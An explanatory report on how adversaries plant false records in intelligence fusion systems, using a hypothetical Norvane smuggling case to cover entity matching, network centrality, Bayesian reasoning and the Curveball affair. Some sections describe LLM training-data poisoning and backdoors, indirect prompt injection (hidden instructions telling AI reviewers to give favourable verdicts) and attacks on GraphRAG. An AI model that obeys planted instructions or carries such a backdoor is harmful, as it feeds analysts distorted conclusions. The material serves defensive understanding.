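An adversary has to get a forged customs form to the intelligence service through a channel the service already uses, such as a shipping archive, a company register or an informant. This is easiest for a government on its own territory, because it also issues the genuine papers. If Norvane's home government stamps a false cargo declaration, examining the stamp won't show that the declaration is false, because the stamp is real.

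An invented person or organisation takes longer to build because it needs a history. The Norvane analyst would probably distrust a director who appeared in a single register last week, but might accept one who also had an old address, two other companies and a mention in the trade press. Entity resolution, working as intended, would link these records and make the director look more real. False records can also distort a knowledge graph in other ways, depending on how the matching works.

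An adversary can invent organisations in the same way. In June 2026, Bloomberg reviewed 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under sanctions. According to The Cipher Brief, the documents describe "Project 2026", a plan to build Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that search engines and AI systems would treat as reliable. The leak is evidence of the firm's intentions, but it doesn't establish that any AI system changed its answers as a result.

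Another Russian operation, Storm-1516, often starts with a fake witness in an AI-generated video. Small blogs and Telegram channels repeat the story in several languages, and then a careless Western outlet may report it without mentioning where it began. A fusion system could count each of these as a separate source, the same mistake as with the three Norvane reports. The mistake can last until an analyst traces the story back to the first video, which becomes harder with each retelling.

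### Training data

Planted text can affect particular answers when a system retrieves it, and may affect many if a model is trained on it. To get text into the training data, however, an adversary has to place it before the developer collects it, and cannot be sure that the developer will keep it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found text there from the Pravda network, from the Russian broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. In some cases a major open model could reproduce such text almost word for word, which shows that it had memorised the propaganda but not that it would repeat the claims in answer to a neutral question.

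In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much planted text it takes to change a model's behaviour. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. Researchers call a hidden behaviour like this a backdoor.

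The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number needed stays roughly constant, large models become easier targets, because their developers collect text from more places. Common Crawl's archive for September 2026 contains 2.17 billion pages, so 250 documents would be about one page in 8.7 million.

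The team found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, the later, smaller round of training that turns a language model into an assistant. In fine-tuning, the number of planted examples still mattered most even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Gibberish is easy to teach a model and easy to notice. Leading a model to a false conclusion about Norvane would be harder, because the false belief would have to compete with whatever true text the model had read. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. A backdoor also does nothing until its trigger appears, so the adversary would have to get the trigger phrase into the analyst's question or a retrieved passage. But a dormant backdoor is hard to find, because the model behaves normally in ordinary tests.

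It is also uncertain how long the effect would last. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The experiments therefore do not support DFRLab's claim that a full and expensive retraining is the only remedy once harmful content is in a model. The researchers did not test whether backdoors survive the full safety training that commercial models receive, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

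In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) points out that people and AI systems now learn from many of the same public sources, including Wikipedia. An analyst who doubts a model's answer and looks it up may therefore consult the same false page that the model learned from, so agreement between the page and the answer would be a weak check.

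### Text that a model reads as an instruction

A language model that drafts from retrieved passages has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from material to summarise. An instruction in one passage to ignore other sources may therefore change what the model does. Security researchers call planting such an instruction indirect prompt injection. The planted text does not have to make a believable claim about Norvane, as an ordinary false report does, because it only has to influence how the model treats the other reports.

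In 2025, some academics hid instructions in their research manuscripts telling any AI reviewer to give a favourable verdict. The instructions were in white or tiny type that a person would not see. Intelligence services also collect documents written by strangers, and have reason to collect those written by their opponents.

The adversary can deliver an instruction by any of the routes above, but its exact wording has to survive processing. A step that reduces a document to names, dates and links will usually discard the instruction, while one that stores whole passages for retrieval will keep it. The adversary must also guess what will work on a model whose other instructions are secret. Designers can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by marking retrieved text as material to be read and training the model not to obey instructions in it.

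The effect recurs each time the model retrieves the passage, until someone deletes the passage. The effect could last longer if the distorted draft goes back into the store as a finished report, because the draft may then mislead later readers even though it contains no instruction. The consequences could also be greater with the AI agents that the CIA plans to use, since an agent can search, send or delete things as well as write.

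### Cases on the public record

Hershkovitz writes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", and his executive summary gives four cases. The first is Microsoft's Tay chatbot, whose behavior users quickly changed in 2016. The second concerns Wikipedia and LAION, a large public collection of images and captions. The third is the Pravda network, and the fourth concerns how altered data could mislead software that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. None of the four involves an intelligence fusion system, and the warfarin case was a research study rather than an enemy operation.

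The other cases described here also do not prove that an adversary deceived a fusion system into a false conclusion. The tyres on the bombers may have been meant to confuse missiles, and nobody has shown that they worked. The false ship tracks reached public websites, but it is unclear whether they misled an intelligence service. The chatbots that repeated Pravda stories were commercial products without access to secret reports.

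The US plan to board a Chinese merchant ship, which was prompted by a false report, came closer to real harm. According to The Cipher Brief, CNN reported that AI had played some part in the episode, citing four people familiar with it. The episode would count as deception only if there were evidence that an adversary had planted the false report.

A lack of confirmed public cases would be weak evidence of how often adversaries plant false data. A service that discovers a deception has good reason to keep quiet, because announcing it would show the adversary which channel had been exposed. The adversary has even more reason to keep quiet while the deception is working, and a service that never discovers it has nothing to report. Britain kept ULTRA secret until the 1970s, so for about thirty years the public could not have learned how the Fortitude planners checked their results.

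Public reports of such deceptions would also be lacking if the deceptions were rare, or if they usually failed because the adversary could not see inside the system, so secrecy isn't evidence of hidden successes. Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, an opinion article, treats poisoned models as a serious danger but says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems.

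## How do false records distort identities and networks?

A planted record changes a person's profile only when matching software attaches it to that person. Suppose an adversary files a false company form that lists Anton Markov's phone number beside the name of A. Markoff, a different man. The software will merge the two men's records only if it compares them and gives the shared number enough weight. Statisticians developed the standard method for this decision in the 1950s and 1960s, using records of births and marriages, and it assumes that errors in the records are accidental.

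### How software scores a match

A store of a million records contains about 500 billion pairs, so the software first uses blocking to discard most of them without a comparison. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) describes the simplest kind, in which the software compares two records only if they agree exactly on chosen fields, such as sex and year of birth. This assumes that those fields contain no errors. If Markov gives a false birth year on one form, a system that blocks on birth year will never compare that form with his others.

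Designers can also block on a key that tolerates small differences. In 1959 a team led by Howard Newcombe wanted to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records, which made 3.9 billion possible pairs. Their program compared only records whose surnames had the same Soundex code, a letter and three digits that similar-sounding names often share. Markov and Markoff, for instance, both become M621. The program found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and about 0.7 percent of its links were wrong. These results are good, but few of the couples probably had any reason to disguise their identities.

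The software then compares the surviving pairs field by field, usually allowing for differences in spelling, and turns the agreements into a score. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard rule in 1969. It starts with the odds that two records belong to the same person before anyone looks at them, and each field that agrees multiplies those odds by *m*/*u*:

odds of a match = prior odds × (*m*₁/*u*₁) × (*m*₂/*u*₂) × …

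Here *m* is the probability that the field agrees if the records belong to one person, and *u* is the probability that it agrees if they belong to two different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to matching software from Britain's Ministry of Justice, describes *m* as largely a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. The probability of a match equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

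The table applies the rule to the two directors, using invented but plausible values. The last two rows are alternatives, and each starts from the odds in the birth-year row.

| Evidence | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Odds of a match | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Surname agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 1 to 11,111 | 0.009% |
| Birth year also agrees | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 1 to 234 | 0.4% |
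| Phone number also agrees, no planting | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 6,000 | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| Phone number also agrees, with planting | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 1 to 39 | 2.5% |

The probability that the two records describe the same man is only 0.4 percent, despite the matching surname and birth year, because about 200 in a million unrelated records would match Markov's on both fields by chance (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02). Markoff's record is probably one of those. The shared phone number raises the probability because unrelated people very rarely have the same one.

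Fellegi and Sunter's full rule has two thresholds. The program links pairs that score above the upper one, keeps pairs below the lower one apart, and leaves those in between for a person to check. Some systems use only one threshold. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, Splink compares records from prisons, probation and the courts, treats every pair above a set probability as the same person, and gives that person a new identifier. With a single threshold of 95 percent, the Norvane system would merge Markov and Markoff without human review.

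Some of the system's merges would be wrong even if nobody had planted false records. If it links 10,000 pairs of records, each with a 96 percent chance of being a correct match, about 400 of the merges will be false on average.

### Planted coincidences

Suppose that adversaries have been planting shared phone numbers, so that one in ten of the unrelated pairs the system compares shares a number. The true value of *u* is then 0.1, the phone number multiplies the odds by only 6, and the probability of a match is about 2.5 percent. The screen still shows 96 percent because the software still uses 0.0001, a value estimated from records that contained no planted numbers.

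Much less planting than this would make the merge probably wrong. Once more than about one in 390 unrelated pairs shares a number, Markov and Markoff are more likely to be two men than one.

Estimating *u* again from current data would not necessarily help. An adversary who puts one phone number on 100 records creates 4,950 matching pairs. In a database of a million records, unrelated people already share numbers in about 50 million pairs if *u* is 0.0001, so the planted pairs raise the total by only about 0.01 percent. The new estimate would still be right on average for the whole database but badly wrong for the few records the adversary targeted.

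Fellegi and Sunter offered a partial remedy: give less weight to agreement on common values. In Binette and Steorts's example, two records that share the first name Xander are more likely to match than two that share John. Software can treat phone numbers the same way. If 300 companies innocently list their accountant's switchboard, agreement on that number should count for little, because it would otherwise cause many false merges. This also weakens an adversary who uses one number hundreds of times. But a number that appears on only two records still looks rare and gets its full weight.

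Multiplying the ratios also assumes that, once we know whether two records describe the same person, agreement on one field doesn't change the probability of agreement on another. This assumption fails when a forger copies Markov's surname, birth year and phone number onto a form, because one act produces all three agreements. The calculation still treats them as independent evidence and multiplies the odds of a match by more than 25 million.

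Records that nobody has falsified can break the assumption too. Binette and Steorts reproduce two entries from a United Nations list of people killed in El Salvador's civil war, "Julian Andres Ramos Rojas" and "Jiliam Rmaos", with the same municipality and date of death. The second name is probably a scanning error and the entries describe one victim, but they could describe a father and son. Statisticians have built models that allow for such dependence. One comparison from 2019 found that these models improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling people apart, but made little difference when the fields were good at it. That finding is reassuring for a hospital or a census office, but it doesn't cover cases where someone fakes the fields that are good at telling people apart.

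### How aliases cause false splits

A person who wants to keep two of his records apart can use the same arithmetic by making a field disagree. Under the formula published by the Australian Bureau of Statistics, a disagreement multiplies the odds of a match by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*) if no data are missing. For birth year that is 0.05/0.98, which cuts the odds about twentyfold. Two records that both belong to Markov, with the same surname and phone number, would score 96 percent if the birth years agreed. If he changes 1979 to 1978 on one of them, the score falls to about 2.7 percent.

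He might also leave the birth year blank. The bureau gives missing values their own weight, which is zero if blanks are equally common among matching and non-matching pairs. In that case the score would be about 35 percent, high enough that a careful system might flag the pair for human review. A false birth year therefore hides him better than a blank one, though how much better depends on the values of *m* and *u*.

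Suspects also tend to tell the police small lies. For *Automatically Detecting Deceptive Criminal Identities*, Wang, Chen and Atabakhsh (2004) worked with a veteran detective in Tucson, Arizona, to pick out 372 records of 24 suspects from the police department's 1.3 million. Each suspect had one true record and several false ones. By the study's percentages, 15 of the 24 had repeatedly given a false first name or a false last name, and 7 had at some point invented both. Of the false dates of birth, 65 percent changed only the day, only the month or only the year. Fourteen suspects had given a false Social Security number, which US tax and benefit offices use to identify people, and nearly all the false numbers differed from the real one by no more than two digits.

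A suspect may misremember a nine-digit number, so Wang, Chen and Atabakhsh counted a wrong number as deception only if something else in the record was also false.

They then wrote a program to link the false records. It compared names by Soundex code, which gives "Pierce" and "Price" the same code but "Cathy" and "Kathy" different ones. To catch matches that Soundex missed, it also used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one piece of text into another. It tried first and last names in both orders because two of the suspects had swapped theirs. Unlike the Fellegi-Sunter rule, it gave name, date of birth, Social Security number and address equal weight.

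For the test, the researchers took another 120 false records belonging to 44 people, used 80 to set the threshold and kept 40 back. Accuracy was 97.4 percent on the first group and 94 percent on the second. The program found every link between records of the same person, and all its errors in the second group were false merges. (The paper calls them "false negatives", though most researchers would call them false positives.)

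This was a promising result for 2004, but the test favored the program. The sample contained only liars whom the police had already identified, so it excluded anyone who had successfully changed every detail. The test also used only records with all four fields filled in. Results from 40 records are also weak evidence of how the program would perform on a store of 1.3 million, which contains about 845 billion pairs. A program that wrongly linked one pair in a million would create about 845,000 false links.

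*Automatically detecting criminal identity deception* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) described most existing techniques as experimental and hard to apply to real cases, partly because so many values are missing from the records. A companion study, *Criminal identity deception and deception detection in law enforcement* (2004), found that police databases contain little information that can expose a false identity, and that officers rely mainly on investigation.

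An intelligence service also faces people who prepare better than a suspect under questioning. A government can give its officer a genuine passport in a name unrelated to his own. Comparing spellings will not connect the two identities, so the service investigating him needs a fingerprint, a photograph or an informant who knew him before he took the new name.

### Two misspelled names

The best-documented false splits in American intelligence came from ordinary mistakes. On 18 November 2009, a Nigerian man went to the US embassy in Abuja to report that his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, might have fallen under the influence of extremists. The son held a US visa, but the White House (2010) review found that the State Department at first believed he did not because his name had been misspelled. A department official told Talking Points Memo that the name was wrong by one letter (*State Dept.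 Didn’t Think Abdulmutallab Had Visa*). On 25 December, Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit.

Better matching software alone might not have stopped the Flight 253 attacker. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) concludes that the consular officer would probably have found his visa with a "fuzzy logic" search, which allows for spelling errors, or by searching for the passport number. But the White House held that the State Department would have revoked the visa only if intelligence agencies had put him on a watchlist, and the evidence they had assembled did not meet the standard for that. The committee replied that the department could have acted by itself. It listed 14 points of failure in all, including a regional division of the CIA that did not search other databases.

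Another false split in the case probably mattered more than the spelling. American agencies held reports about a man linked to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, whom the White House review called "an individual now believed to be Mr. Abdulmutallab". Nobody connected those reports with the worried father's son. The review described the information as fragmentary and embedded in a large volume of other data, so software may have had no single field to match on.

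The records are clearer in the case of Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013. In March 2011 Russia's security service, the FSB, warned the FBI about him in a memorandum that gave two wrong dates of birth. The FBI's English translation spelled his name "Tsarnayev". The bureau later pointed out that Cyrillic names have no standard spelling in Roman letters. An FBI agent found the right spelling and birth date, and a border officer on the agent's task force created a correct alert in a border-control database.

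In September the FSB sent substantially the same warning to the CIA, which passed it to the National Counterterrorism Center, whose classified database of terrorist identities supplies records to the watchlist. According to the Inspectors General (2014) of four US agencies and departments, the warning led to four more entries in the border database, one for each combination of two surnames and two wrong birth dates. The man then had five alerts, only one of which described him correctly.

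Tsarnaev flew to Russia in January 2012 and came back in July. When he left, border officials identified him as a possible subject of interest but gave other passengers priority. When he returned, an officer scanned his residence card, took his fingerprints, confirmed his identity and let him in. Investigators disagree about how much the misspelling of his name was to blame. The Inspectors General point to differences in border procedures and to the correct alert, which had stopped appearing in March on the screens of officers making the initial check. *The Road to Boston* (2014), a report by the House Homeland Security Committee's majority staff, gave more weight to the other alerts. In a passage quoted by Good Morning America, it suggested as one possibility that the TECS database had failed to connect "the erroneous TECS alert with the real Tamerlan Tsarnaev".

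The two accounts are compatible, because with the correctly spelled alert switched off, only the misspelled ones could have stopped him. Even if they had, a second inspection might have found nothing, and FBI officials disagreed about whether they would have reopened his case because of the trip.

Neither misspelling is evidence of deception. The "y" in "Tsarnayev" came from a translator. The FSB did report that Tsarnaev had considered changing his surname to "Tsarni", which might have created a deliberate false split if he had done it before the trip. But the alert would have looked the same if he had chosen the spelling "Tsarnayev" himself, so a service cannot tell an alias from a typing error from the mismatch alone.

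### How one bad link spreads

Most people leave more than two records, so the software has to turn its pairwise matches into groups. If record A matches B, and B matches C, it usually treats all three as one person, even if A and C look quite different. Stone (2024), in *Identifying “problematic” record linkage clusters using graph measures*, calls this step transitive closure. Splink has a standard function for it, which groups all records connected by any chain of matches above the threshold.

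Such chains are useful against aliases. If a man's name changes from Tsarnaev to Tsarnayev to Tsarni across records, grouping can link all three versions even if the first and last would fail a direct comparison. But chains can spread mistakes just as easily. If Markov has five records and Markoff has four, there are 20 possible pairs between them. Nineteen may be obvious non-matches, but if the twentieth contains the planted phone number and passes the threshold, all nine records end up in one profile.

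A false record that has one man's address and another man's phone number may match both men's records, even though those records don't match each other. The risk grows with the adversary's patience and with the size of the group of records, because every added record is another chance for a false link.

The pattern of links in a group of records can reveal such a merge. In Markov's case, a single link joins two sets of records, each densely connected within itself. Splink's guidance calls such a link a bridge and warns that it may signal a false match. *Identifying “problematic” clusters in record linkage using graph measures* evaluates whether combinations of similar measures can find groups that mix two or more real people, using data with varying amounts of corruption and duplication. The aim is to reduce expensive manual checking. But the records of a woman who married, moved and changed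 her phone number may also be joined by a single link, even though they are all hers. An adversary can also avoid creating a bridge by planting two connecting records instead of one.

### From a false merge to a false broker

Once the merged profile enters the knowledge graph, it changes how other people appear. Suppose Markov deals with four machine-parts suppliers and Markoff with four dock workers, and none of the eight has any other connection. Analysts often measure a person's importance in a network by betweenness centrality, which counts the pairs of other people whose shortest connection runs through that person, with partial credit when several connections are equally short. Markov and Markoff each lie between six pairs, but the merged man lies between 28 because he also appears to connect every supplier to every dock worker.

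Sixteen of those 28 pairs consist of a supplier and a dock worker who have no real connection. An analyst who suspects Norvane of smuggling missile parts would find this pattern very interesting, because two ordinary businessmen now appear to be one broker who connects the people who make the parts with the people who load the ships.

The merge doubles the director's contacts from four to eight, but multiplies his betweenness by almost five. If each man had 20 contacts, it would falsely connect 400 pairs of contacts. False merges therefore tend to push people towards the top of the list that analysts use to decide whom to investigate.

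A false split has the opposite effect, because it records one person as two. If a man really deals with both groups, but uses the name Markov with the suppliers and Markoff with the dock workers, the graph shows two minor figures who each lie between six pairs of people. The 16 connections that make him important disappear, although every link in the graph is true. This requires only that he use two names and that the system fail to connect them.

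Binette and Steorts warn that analysts who ignore uncertainty about matches become overconfident in the results they base on them. A system could keep that uncertainty by storing the 96 percent figure with the merged profile and calculating centrality both with and without the merge. Analysts can also make this comparison by hand. In Markov's case, it would at least show that his importance depends on one phone number, but it would not show that the 96 percent figure is wrong.

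### Random errors and chosen errors

In *On the Robustness of Centrality Measures under Conditions of Imperfect Data*, Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006) tested how errors in network data affect centrality scores. They generated random networks of various sizes and densities, added or removed people and links at random, and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. Accuracy fell smoothly and predictably as errors increased, and several centrality measures responded in much the same way. Accuracy generally fell less in dense networks than in sparse ones, except when links were missing.

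A service whose errors come from misread documents and old records can estimate how far to trust a centrality ranking if it knows roughly how many of its links are wrong. Borgatti and colleagues suggested that analysts might put confidence intervals around centrality scores, but only for random networks with random errors. Real networks have families, firms and cliques, and the experiment did not include false merges, which change many paths at once.

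An adversary chooses links deliberately. In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2018) asked whether a leader could rearrange a few relationships so that network analysis would overlook him while he kept his influence. They proved that finding the best arrangement is computationally hard, but a simple rule of thumb based only on the leader's immediate contacts worked surprisingly well. They applied it to a network of the September 11 hijackers and their associates, and found that changing very few links could disguise Mohamed Atta's leading position.

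A small example shows why so few changes are enough. A leader with four contacts who do not know each other lies between all six pairs of them, so his betweenness is 6. If he drops his link to one contact, a deputy, and the deputy links to the other three, the leader can still reach everybody within two steps. But he and the deputy now have links to the same three people and a betweenness of 1.5 each, so their positions in the network no longer show which of them is the leader.

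Here, too, every link in the graph may be true, because the leader has changed his real relationships. The change carries a risk, since messages to the deputy now pass through someone else who could delay or betray them. An adversary who controls what the service sees could instead keep his relationships as they were and try to create the same effect with false records. He would find it easier to add a false link than to remove a true one that the service already knows about, so it would be easier to frame a bystander as a broker than to hide a real one.

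A service can learn little about its exposure to deception from the total error rate. If 100 of 10,000 links are wrong at random, most people's importance scores will barely change, and an important person will probably still look important. But a single wrong link, deliberately chosen, may make the answer to the analyst's question false even though 99.99 percent of the links are correct. A confidence interval based on random errors would not account for this.

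Deliberately chosen errors can fail because the adversary has to guess what the service's graph looks like around the person in question. A link he removes from one channel may survive in another, and the service can use several measures of importance, some of which he may not know. Waniek and colleagues tested hiding against analysis of a network map, not against analysts who could also read letters or question an informant.

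### When a language model builds the graph

Many newer matching programs learn which differences between records matter by training on pairs labelled with the right answers, instead of multiplying probabilities that a person can inspect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Deep Learning for Entity Resolution by Risk Analysis*, point out that this relies on live data resembling the training data. When the two differ, even a well-trained program may perform poorly or give wrong answers with high confidence. The problem with *u* recurs here, but nobody can look up the faulty number.

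Chen and colleagues proposed adapting the program to the data it will face. Their method learns simple warning rules, for example that two records of one academic paper should not have different publication years, and uses them to find and correct matches that look risky. In their experiments, this improved accuracy considerably. The method should help with changes that aren't meant to deceive, such as a new registry that formats names differently. It seems less suited to countering an adversary who supplies some of the new data and can make planted records agree on whatever the rules check.

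Large language models can now match records with little or no special training. In *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2025) found that the best models needed at most a few examples to do about as well as smaller models trained on thousands, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of items. Such a model may recognize Markov and Markoff as two spellings of one Russian surname. The tests used mostly product listings, along with academic publications, and none of the records had been deliberately disguised, so the results measure ordinary accuracy, not resistance to deception.

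Language models also build knowledge graphs. In GraphRAG, a form of retrieval-augmented generation, a model extracts people, places and relationships from a collection of documents, then answers questions using both the resulting graph and the text. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that planted passages designed for ordinary retrieval worked less well against GraphRAG. But the graph also gave attackers a new target, because many questions depend on the same relationship. A false link between Markov and Norvane could affect answers about the company's cargo, Markov's travels and who pays him. An attack aimed at such shared relationships succeeded in up to 98 percent of cases.

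Small edits to existing documents can do similar harm. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed words that a model uses to work out who is doing what, such as pronouns. Altering fewer than 0.05 percent of the words cut the system's accuracy in answering questions from 95 to 50 percent. A more selective attack rewrote the passages around particular people or things and produced the attacker's chosen answer 93.1 percent of the time.

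The selective version is the greater worry for an intelligence service, because a system that is wrong only about Norvane may go unnoticed, while one that suddenly gets half its answers wrong will attract attention within days. Both experiments used laboratory document collections that the researchers could alter. A foreign government would not normally have that much access to a classified store, but it could still write the customs forms, company filings and news stories that the service copies into the store. The model would then extract relationships from these documents before any analyst had read them.

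## How does planted evidence change the ranking of hypotheses?

Once the Norvane reports are in the knowledge graph, the system or the analyst must decide which explanation they support. The standard mathematics for this is Bayes' rule, which the matching software has already used to judge whether Markov and Markoff are one man. Here a likelihood ratio, the fraction on the right, takes the place of *m*/*u*:

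odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose the analyst initially gives missile parts a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The customs document, the news item and the informant's account would each point to missile parts with probability 0.8 if the parts are there and 0.2 if they are not. Each report then multiplies the odds by four. If the three reports are independent, together they multiply the odds by 64, to 64 to 9, or a probability of about 88 percent.

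If all three reports come from the customs document, the second and third add no evidence. The odds rise only to 4 to 9, which makes the probability of missile parts 31 percent. The reports read the same whether or not they share a source, so the analyst must trace each one to its origin to know whether the probability is 88 or 31 percent. Many real cases fall in between. For example, the informant may have seen some crates himself but decided what was in them after reading the news.

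Copying of this kind may be innocent. To allow for an adversary, the analyst needs another explanation on the list.

### Adding a deception hypothesis

This time, suppose that somebody wants the service to accuse Norvane wrongly, perhaps to embarrass the service when inspectors find gearboxes in the crates. The analyst keeps the probability of missile parts at 10 percent, and assigns 85 percent to ordinary cargo and 5 percent to ordinary cargo with a planted story. If there is a planted story, the probability that it produces all the reports together is 0.9.

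To compare the explanations, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by the probability of seeing all three reports if that explanation is true:

- missile parts: 0.10 × 0.8³ = 0.0512
- ordinary cargo: 0.85 × 0.2³ = 0.0068
- ordinary cargo, planted story: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0450

Dividing each result by the total, 0.103, gives about 50, 7 and 44 percent (the figures add to 101 because of rounding). The three reports nearly rule out an innocent coincidence, but they hardly distinguish a real shipment from a staged one. The table shows how further evidence changes the result.

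| Evidence | Missile parts | Ordinary cargo | Ordinary cargo, planted story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Three agreeing reports | 50% | 7% | 44% |
| Four agreeing reports | 47% | 2% | 52% |
| Three reports and a positive road sensor | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Three reports and a negative road sensor | 17% | 11% | 72% |

A fourth agreeing report slightly lowers the probability that missile parts are there, to 47 percent, and puts deception ahead at 52 percent. Even if the parts are there, four honest, independent sources that are each right 80 percent of the time will all report them only 41 percent of the time. An adversary who controls all four channels can make them agree much more often.

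This result assumes that the planted reports succeed or fail together, so adding a fourth leaves the probability at 0.9. If each planted report had a separate 10 percent chance of failing, missile parts would stay ahead until the sixth report. The calculation also assumes that genuine reports would be independent. If the sources would have copied one another anyway, their agreement isn't suspicious, and the three explanations have probabilities of 27, 58 and 15 percent. An analyst who finds that the journalist used the customs document should therefore become less confident in missile parts, without concluding that somebody planted the story.

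The 5 percent starting probability for deception is a guess, and it strongly affects the result. If it were 1 percent, missile parts would be at 76 percent after three reports and deception at 13 percent. With a starting probability of about 5.7 percent, the two would be equally likely. There is no public data on how often adversaries plant stories like this one, so an analyst would do better to show the ranking for several starting probabilities than to defend one. A system that leaves deception off the list in effect sets its starting probability to zero, and will report an 88 percent probability for missile parts.

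### Evidence the adversary does not control

A different kind of source can help the service more than a fifth report can. Suppose the service has hidden a sensor beside the road to Norvane's quay. The sensor gives a positive reading with probability 0.8 if the lorries carry missile parts and 0.05 if they carry anything else. After the three reports, a positive reading raises the probability of missile parts from 50 to 94 percent. A negative reading lowers it to 17 percent and makes a planted story the leading explanation, at 72 percent.

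A reading can move the ranking this far because the sensor responds to the cargo, and the people who planted the documents cannot control it. If they knew where the sensor was and could trigger it 80 percent of the time, the probability of missile parts after a positive reading would be only 53 percent, even though the sensor's error rate in ordinary use would be the same. So the analyst also has to ask who could have influenced a reading, because an accuracy figure from a test range does not account for deliberate interference.

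Missing evidence can help too. Suppose a service would expect to see extra guards on the quay 70 percent of the time if Norvane were loading missile parts, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. If it watches and sees no extra guards, the probability of missile parts falls from 50 to about 25 percent. *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) found that including such negative evidence along with positive observations improved the performance of its models. But the absence of guards is evidence only if somebody looked for them. In a knowledge graph, an empty field for guards may mean that an observer saw none or that nobody was there, and software that treats both as "no guards" will lower the probability of missile parts even when nobody was watching.

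### Curveball and the hundred reports

The best-known case of one source looking like many comes from the American assessments of Iraq before the 2003 invasion. An Iraqi code-named Curveball claimed that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile factories. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, cites a CBS News report that identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, who had arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999. A foreign service questioned him and refused to let the Americans do so. It passed its accounts of the interviews to the Defense HUMINT Service, a Pentagon agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

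The WMD Commission (2005), which President Bush appointed to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, traced what happened to these reports. Earlier estimates had said that Iraq could have biological weapons. Largely because of Curveball, a national estimate in October 2002 said with "high confidence" that Iraq had them. It attributed its judgement about mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", which were Curveball and three people who had supplied one report each.

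None of the three gave much support. One later retracted his story. Another had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense HUMINT Service had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it neither recalled his report nor attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise the report as his. By July his claim was back in finished intelligence, and it later appeared in the October estimate and then in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations. A database that linked each report to its source, and each source to any warnings about him, could have prevented this mistake.

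Under Bayes' rule, repeated reports from one source can badly distort a probability if a system treats them as independent. Suppose a system receives 100 reports from one man and gives each a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, so that a single report barely changes the odds. Together, the reports multiply the odds by about 13,800 and raise a 10 percent probability to 99.9 percent. A fusion system that adds a little weight for every report could make this error, though the analysts did not calculate this way.

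Analysts checked parts of Curveball's story. His descriptions were detailed and technically feasible, and images showed buildings where he said they were. At a meeting in December 2002, a CIA operations officer objected that the images proved only that Curveball had been to these places, and that he could have learned some of what he knew from public sources. A liar who has visited a building can describe it about as well as an honest witness can, so an accurate description does little to tell them apart.

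Images of a site showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile factories used. This should have counted against his account, but analysts put it aside and speculated that Iraq had built a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. They applied the deception hypothesis only to evidence against the weapons. A CIA memorandum likewise described years of fruitless searches as a sign that the factories were well hidden. But a failed search can never be evidence that the factories exist, because a search for factories that don't exist always fails. If a search for well-hidden factories fails 95 percent of the time, each failure is weak evidence against their existence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95.

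After the invasion, Curveball looked at photographs of two captured trailers and identified parts like those he had described. The CIA cited the trailers as probable mobile factories, so his account and the trailers seemed to corroborate each other. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. Travel records showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a factory. The CIA withdrew his reporting in May 2004. By then he had also influenced assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

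CIA investigators found no evidence that any organisation had directed him, and suggested that he lied to get permanent asylum. His case therefore doesn't fit the deception hypothesis. The Norvane calculation similarly omits the possibility that an informant invents missile parts for money.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

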